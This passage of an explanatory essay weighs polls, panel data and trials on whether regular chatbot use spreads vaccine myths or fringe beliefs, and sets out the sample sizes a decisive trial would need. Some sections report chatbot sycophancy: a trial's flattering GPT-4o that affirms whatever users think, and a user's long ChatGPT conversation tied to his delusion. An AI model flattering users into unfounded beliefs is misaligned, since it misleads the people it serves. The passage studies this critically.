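Every log in the Stanford study contained delusions, so the study can't show what happens to chatbot users in general. Surveys cover ordinary users, and trials can compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't.

### The KFF poll

KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) asked 2,480 US adults in May 2026 whether four false claims about vaccines were definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. It also asked how often they used AI tools or chatbots for health information. KFF defined frequent use as at least once a week. Frequent users made up 20% of adults, including 7% who used the tools every day.

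One of the claims was that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccines have been proven to cause autism in children. Among people who used AI for health weekly, 35% said this was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never used it for health. *Provider Trust, Social Media Use Can Shape Vaccine Myth Belief* (Atta, 2026) gives the figures for people who used AI or social media for health monthly or occasionally.

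| Used for health information | Weekly or more | Monthly or occasionally | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools or chatbots | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| Social media | 37% | 30% | 16% |

The gap between weekly users and non-users is 15 points for AI and 21 for social media. The difference between 29% and 35% among AI users is about as large as its margin of error, judging by the margins KFF gives for groups of similar size. So the poll is stronger evidence that weekly users differ from non-users than that belief keeps rising with use.

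Most of these believers were unsure. Of all adults, 4% called the autism claim definitely true and 22% probably true. Picking "probably true" in a poll shows much less conviction than Allan Brooks had when he wrote to the National Security Agency.

AI use was also linked to believing that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles and that mRNA vaccines, the type used against COVID-19, can change a person's DNA. KFF reports no such link for the fourth claim, that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Weekly social media users, by contrast, were more likely than non-users to believe all four claims.

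KFF says the links remained statistically significant after it controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. Its news release, *Poll* (2026), also lists insurance status. But KFF doesn't say how large the gaps were after these adjustments.

### Belief over time

If chatbots spread these myths, belief in the myths should have grown as more people used chatbots. In June 2024, KFF found that 13% of adults used AI for health at least weekly and 63% never did. By May 2026, those shares were 20% and 41%. The table shows how many adults called each claim definitely or probably true.

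| Claim | Earlier polls | May 2026 | Link with weekly AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines cause autism | 24% (June 2023), 24% (January 2025), 25% (April 2025) | 26% | Yes |
| Measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 19% (March 2024), 19% (April 2025) | 17% | Yes |
| mRNA vaccines can change DNA | 30% (April 2025) | 24% | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus | 20% (June 2023), 26% (January 2025) | 27% | None reported |

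If AI use caused all of the differences among the 35%, 29% and 20% in the autism question, the growth in use since June 2024 would have raised belief among all adults by about 2.5 points. Belief rose by about 2 points, but a change that small could easily be sampling error.

The other claims fit the idea less well. Belief in the claim about mRNA vaccines fell by 6 points in 13 months, although weekly AI users were more likely to believe it. The share of adults who had heard the claim also fell, from 45% to 36%, so people may have been coming across it less. The claim about COVID-19 deaths gained the most believers, but KFF reports no link between believing it and AI use, and nearly all of the rise came before 2025. Many things besides chatbots affect beliefs about vaccines, so these trends can't rule out an effect from chatbots, but they do show that any such effect was too small to outweigh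 the others.

### Why the gap isn't proof

People choose whether to ask a chatbot about their health, and those who already believe a myth may be more likely to do so. An odds ratio shows how strong this self-selection would have to be to explain the gap in belief. The odds of believing the autism claim were 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54, among weekly users and 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, among non-users, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.15.

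The odds ratio is the same whether we compare the odds of belief between users and non-users or the odds of use between believers and non-believers. Among 1,000 adults matching the poll, 200 are weekly users, of whom 70 believe the claim, and 410 are non-users, of whom 82 believe it. Among the believers in these two groups, the odds of being a weekly user rather than a non-user are 70 ÷ 82, or 0.85. Among the non-believers, they are 130 ÷ 328, or 0.40. The ratio of these odds is again 2.15.

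The poll would look the same if no chatbot had ever changed anyone's mind about vaccines, but 46% of those believers had taken up weekly use, compared with 28% of the non-believers. That difference is plausible because people who distrust doctors have a reason both to believe that vaccines cause autism and to take their questions elsewhere. In the same poll, 39% of adults without a health care provider they trusted believed the autism claim, compared with 24% of those who had one. According to KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard*, about one in five people who ask AI about their health give the cost or difficulty of getting care as a major reason. KFF's published list of controls for the AI link doesn't include having a trusted provider.

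Social media use isn't on the list either, and people who ask chatbots about their health may often look for health advice on TikTok too. KFF doesn't publish the overlap. The next table uses invented shares that match the poll's totals for both kinds of use, and assumes that belief in the autism claim depends only on social media use.

| Use of AI for health | Weekly social media users | Occasional | Never | Expected belief | Belief in the poll |
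|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% | 35% |
| Monthly or occasional | 25% | 49% | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| Never | 10% | 25% | 65% | 22% | 20% |

With this much overlap, there would be a gap of 11 points even if chatbots had no effect. The real overlap may be weaker, and KFF could check whether a gap remains between weekly and non-weekly AI users who use social media equally often.

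Chatbots could even be reducing belief. For example, 40% of weekly users might have believed the claim before they started using chatbots, and chatbots might have talked enough of them out of it to bring the share down to the 35% the poll found. A single poll can't show whether chatbots raised or lowered belief, because it doesn't record what users believed beforehand.

### Regular users in other studies

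A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could record what each person believed at the start. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations in the spring of 2025. Each person talked to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, about the same topic every week. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about maths.

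After each conversation, participants rated how far it had changed their opinion. This is a poor measure of belief change, because someone who reports a large change might have moved towards the truth or away from it. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there is no comparison group. The conversations were also unusual, since the researchers secretly told the models to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and never to let the user change the subject. But *Talk2AI* is a dataset for others to analyse, and the full conversations are public, so researchers could compare what people wrote about their topic in the first and fourth weeks.

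The short experiments had conflicting results on how easily regular users change their minds. Costello and colleagues found them harder to persuade for or against a conspiracy theory, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, weekly users moved away from their initial leanings more than others did. Neither study found regular users especially prone to adopt a conspiracy theory or become more fixed in their own views. Regular users may still be more likely to believe a vaccine myth, particularly one they believed before they used AI.

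Interviews give a better idea of why people keep using a chatbot that misleads them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, and home and office visits. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot.

Many participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and those who did rarely cut back after it made a mistake. An American medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying he had never trusted it. This suggests that errors may not drive users away from an inaccurate chatbot, although people who expect errors may also be less likely to believe them.

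The people who used chatbots in the most sensitive parts of their lives tended to have the least stable lives, with money problems, for example, or little support from family and friends. They also reported the largest benefits. A business owner said AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, and 51 volunteers can't show how common either outcome is. But if unstable circumstances lead people both to rely on chatbots and to adopt unusual beliefs, surveys will find a link between the two even where chatbots do no harm. KFF's controls would account for only part of this.

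### Three weeks of flattery

Random assignment removes self-selection, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in May 2026, comes closest to testing sustained use. The researchers recruited 1,364 Americans to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end.

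People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations, four a week, each with 7 to 20 turns. They chose personal topics from a list of 16 that the researchers designed around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some damage. The flattering version affirmed whatever the user thought. For the neutral version, a second step removed validating language from each reply, because GPT-4o flatters a little even without instructions to do so.

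By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. People with the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

These outcomes concern relationships and advice. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask about vaccines, conspiracies or any other fringe belief, but some of what they measured bears on how a false belief might grow. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user becomes surer with each round of agreement, whereas people in the trial became no more certain of their own perspective, or slightly less certain, over the three weeks. They were also no more certain with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one.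 Flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on whether people rated themselves as better than average. People did feel better understood by the chatbot over time, and this was the only measure taken after every conversation that rose.

This is some evidence against the idea that repeated agreement adds up, but it had little chance to add up in this trial. The researchers reset the chat history before each conversation, and participants moved between topics instead of developing one theory. Brooks also used ChatGPT for three weeks, but he spent 300 hours on one idea, in a conversation that kept everything he and ChatGPT had already said.

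Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This suggests that flattery affects the typical user a little, contrary to the view that nearly all the harm falls on a vulnerable few. But the trial was too small to detect rare harm. With about 340 people in each group, a delusion that affected one user in 1,000 would most likely not have appeared at all.

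### A month of spotting fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, measured whether people could tell true from false. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the same items with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web and had instructions to steer them to the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

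People were 21 points more accurate with the chatbot than before using it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they accepted more fake items as real. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

The evidence for that is thin. Each person judged only about four new items at the end of each session, so a drop of 15.3 points means roughly six more mistakes for every ten people. The analysis included 67 of the 105 people who started. Most importantly, no group did the same sessions without a chatbot, and people might get worse by the end of their third 40-minute session simply because they are bored. Before they used the chatbot in that session, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study,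 but the drop was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may explain part of the decline within sessions.

Being worse at spotting fakes is also different from holding a fringe belief. Someone who mistakes a fake photograph of a protest for a real one may forget it by the evening. Worse detection could matter more if people who rely on a chatbot stop checking claims about their own health, but the study didn't test this.

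*Talk2AI* and these two trials all lasted weeks, but none tested whether ordinary use changes belief in a fringe claim. The debunking experiments did follow such beliefs for two months, but only after a single conversation. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) likewise describes a trial that tracked belief in health myths for four weeks after participants watched one twelve-minute AI-generated video.

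### Counting homemade theories

Moderators of science forums and staff of preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, see the fringe theories that people submit. If chatbots convince many people that they have made a discovery, some of them will try to publish it. A rise in AI-assisted theories could therefore be an early sign of harm that clinics would not record.

But the count depends on how many people hold a theory and on how many of them write it up. Suppose 1,000 visitors to a physics forum have a homemade theory of gravity, and 2% of them post it in a given month, so the moderators receive 20 theories. If a chatbot then lets people produce a tidy paper with equations in an afternoon, and the share who post rises to 10%, the moderators receive 100, even though nobody has acquired a new belief.

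A few prolific people could have the same effect by posting every week. Moderators may also label more submissions as AI-assisted because they have learned to recognise the style, or fewer because the style has improved. The count would exclude anyone whom a chatbot talked out of a theory before he posted it, as well as the woman with the fillings, who has no reason to write a paper.

Moderators could learn more by counting people instead of submissions and asking each newcomer when they first had the idea and whether they had used a chatbot by then. They still wouldn't know the total number of chatbot users from which the submitters came, or how many submitters would have formed a theory without a chatbot.

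### What a decisive trial would need

To measure the effect of sustained use directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, let them use it as they liked for months, and measure their beliefs before and after. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a trial of this kind for political attitudes, which nobody has yet run. For six months, one group would have no access to the chatbot, another would use it freely, and a third would use a version that presents several perspectives and avoids affirming any one of them. In a similar trial of fringe beliefs, the third group would help show whether a chatbot's agreement with users changes what they believe. If beliefs drifted with the ordinary chatbot but not with the balanced one, the likely cause would be the way the ordinary chatbot responds to users.

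The proposal calls for 600 to 900 people, which would be far too few here. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if an effect of a given size is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding it. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of believers at the end in the two groups. To detect a rise from 20% to 22%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 people per group.

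| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Belief rises from 20% to 30% | 290 |
| Belief rises from 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| A serious harm rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |

The proposal's 200 to 300 people per group could thus find only an enormous effect on a yes-or-no measure of belief.

These figures assume that everyone follows their assignment. In practice, some people with access won't use the chatbot, and some in the control group will use another one. The proposal lists both problems. Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second use a chatbot, and use raises belief from 20% to 22%. Belief would then be 21.6% in the first group and 20.6% in the second. This halves the difference from two percentage points to one and raises the number of people needed to about 26,000 per group, or about 97,000 per group for the rare harm.

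People also drop out. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups didn't complete all 12 sessions, even though they were paid to. Of the 2,644 people who registered for *Talk2AI*, only 29% were in the final data. When a harm is rare, who drops out matters even more than how many people do. With 23,500 people per group, the researchers would expect about 47 cases among chatbot users and 23 or 24 in the control group. If a dozen of the 47 stopped answering surveys because they were too absorbed in a discovery, about half the difference would disappear.

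Asking people to rate their belief from 0 to 100, before and after, would make small average effects easier to find. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 between the two surveys, about 1,250 people per group are enough to detect an average shift of 2 points. But an average can hide rare, large changes. If one person in 1,000 moves from 10 to 90 and the others stay where they are, the average rises by only 0.08 points. The trial would need to measure both the average shift and the number of people whose beliefs change a lot, with the larger sample for the latter.

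Researchers would also have to choose which beliefs to ask about. A fixed list of vaccine myths would miss a belief unique to one person, such as a man's belief that he has discovered a new mathematics in his chats. They should therefore also ask people to describe any discovery or unusual belief of their own, and have experts judge it without knowing which group the person was in. The survey questions can themselves affect beliefs, because someone who has just rated a claim about mercury may ask a chatbot about it. In the trial of AI videos on women's health, researchers partly addressed this problem by including statements in each later survey that the participant had not seen, so they could separate the effect of repeated questions from real changes in belief.

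With participants' consent, the researchers could link the answers to chat logs. If belief in a myth rose among chatbot users, the logs would show whether they had discussed it with the chatbot and whether the chatbot had invented evidence, agreed or objected. But the logs couldn't replace random assignment. Comparing people who chatted for three hours a day with those who chatted for ten minutes would bring back the self-selection the trial was meant to remove.

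Finding a control group gets harder as chatbots spread. Researchers could recruit people who don't use one and give half of them a free subscription, but people who have avoided chatbots may not react like those who sought them out. Chatbot companies could test some questions more easily. OpenAI could randomly give willing users either the ordinary chatbot or one that disagrees with them more often, then survey their beliefs for months. Two groups of 23,500 would make up about 0.004% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The trial would show whether one version is safer than the other, but not whether either is safer than using no chatbot.
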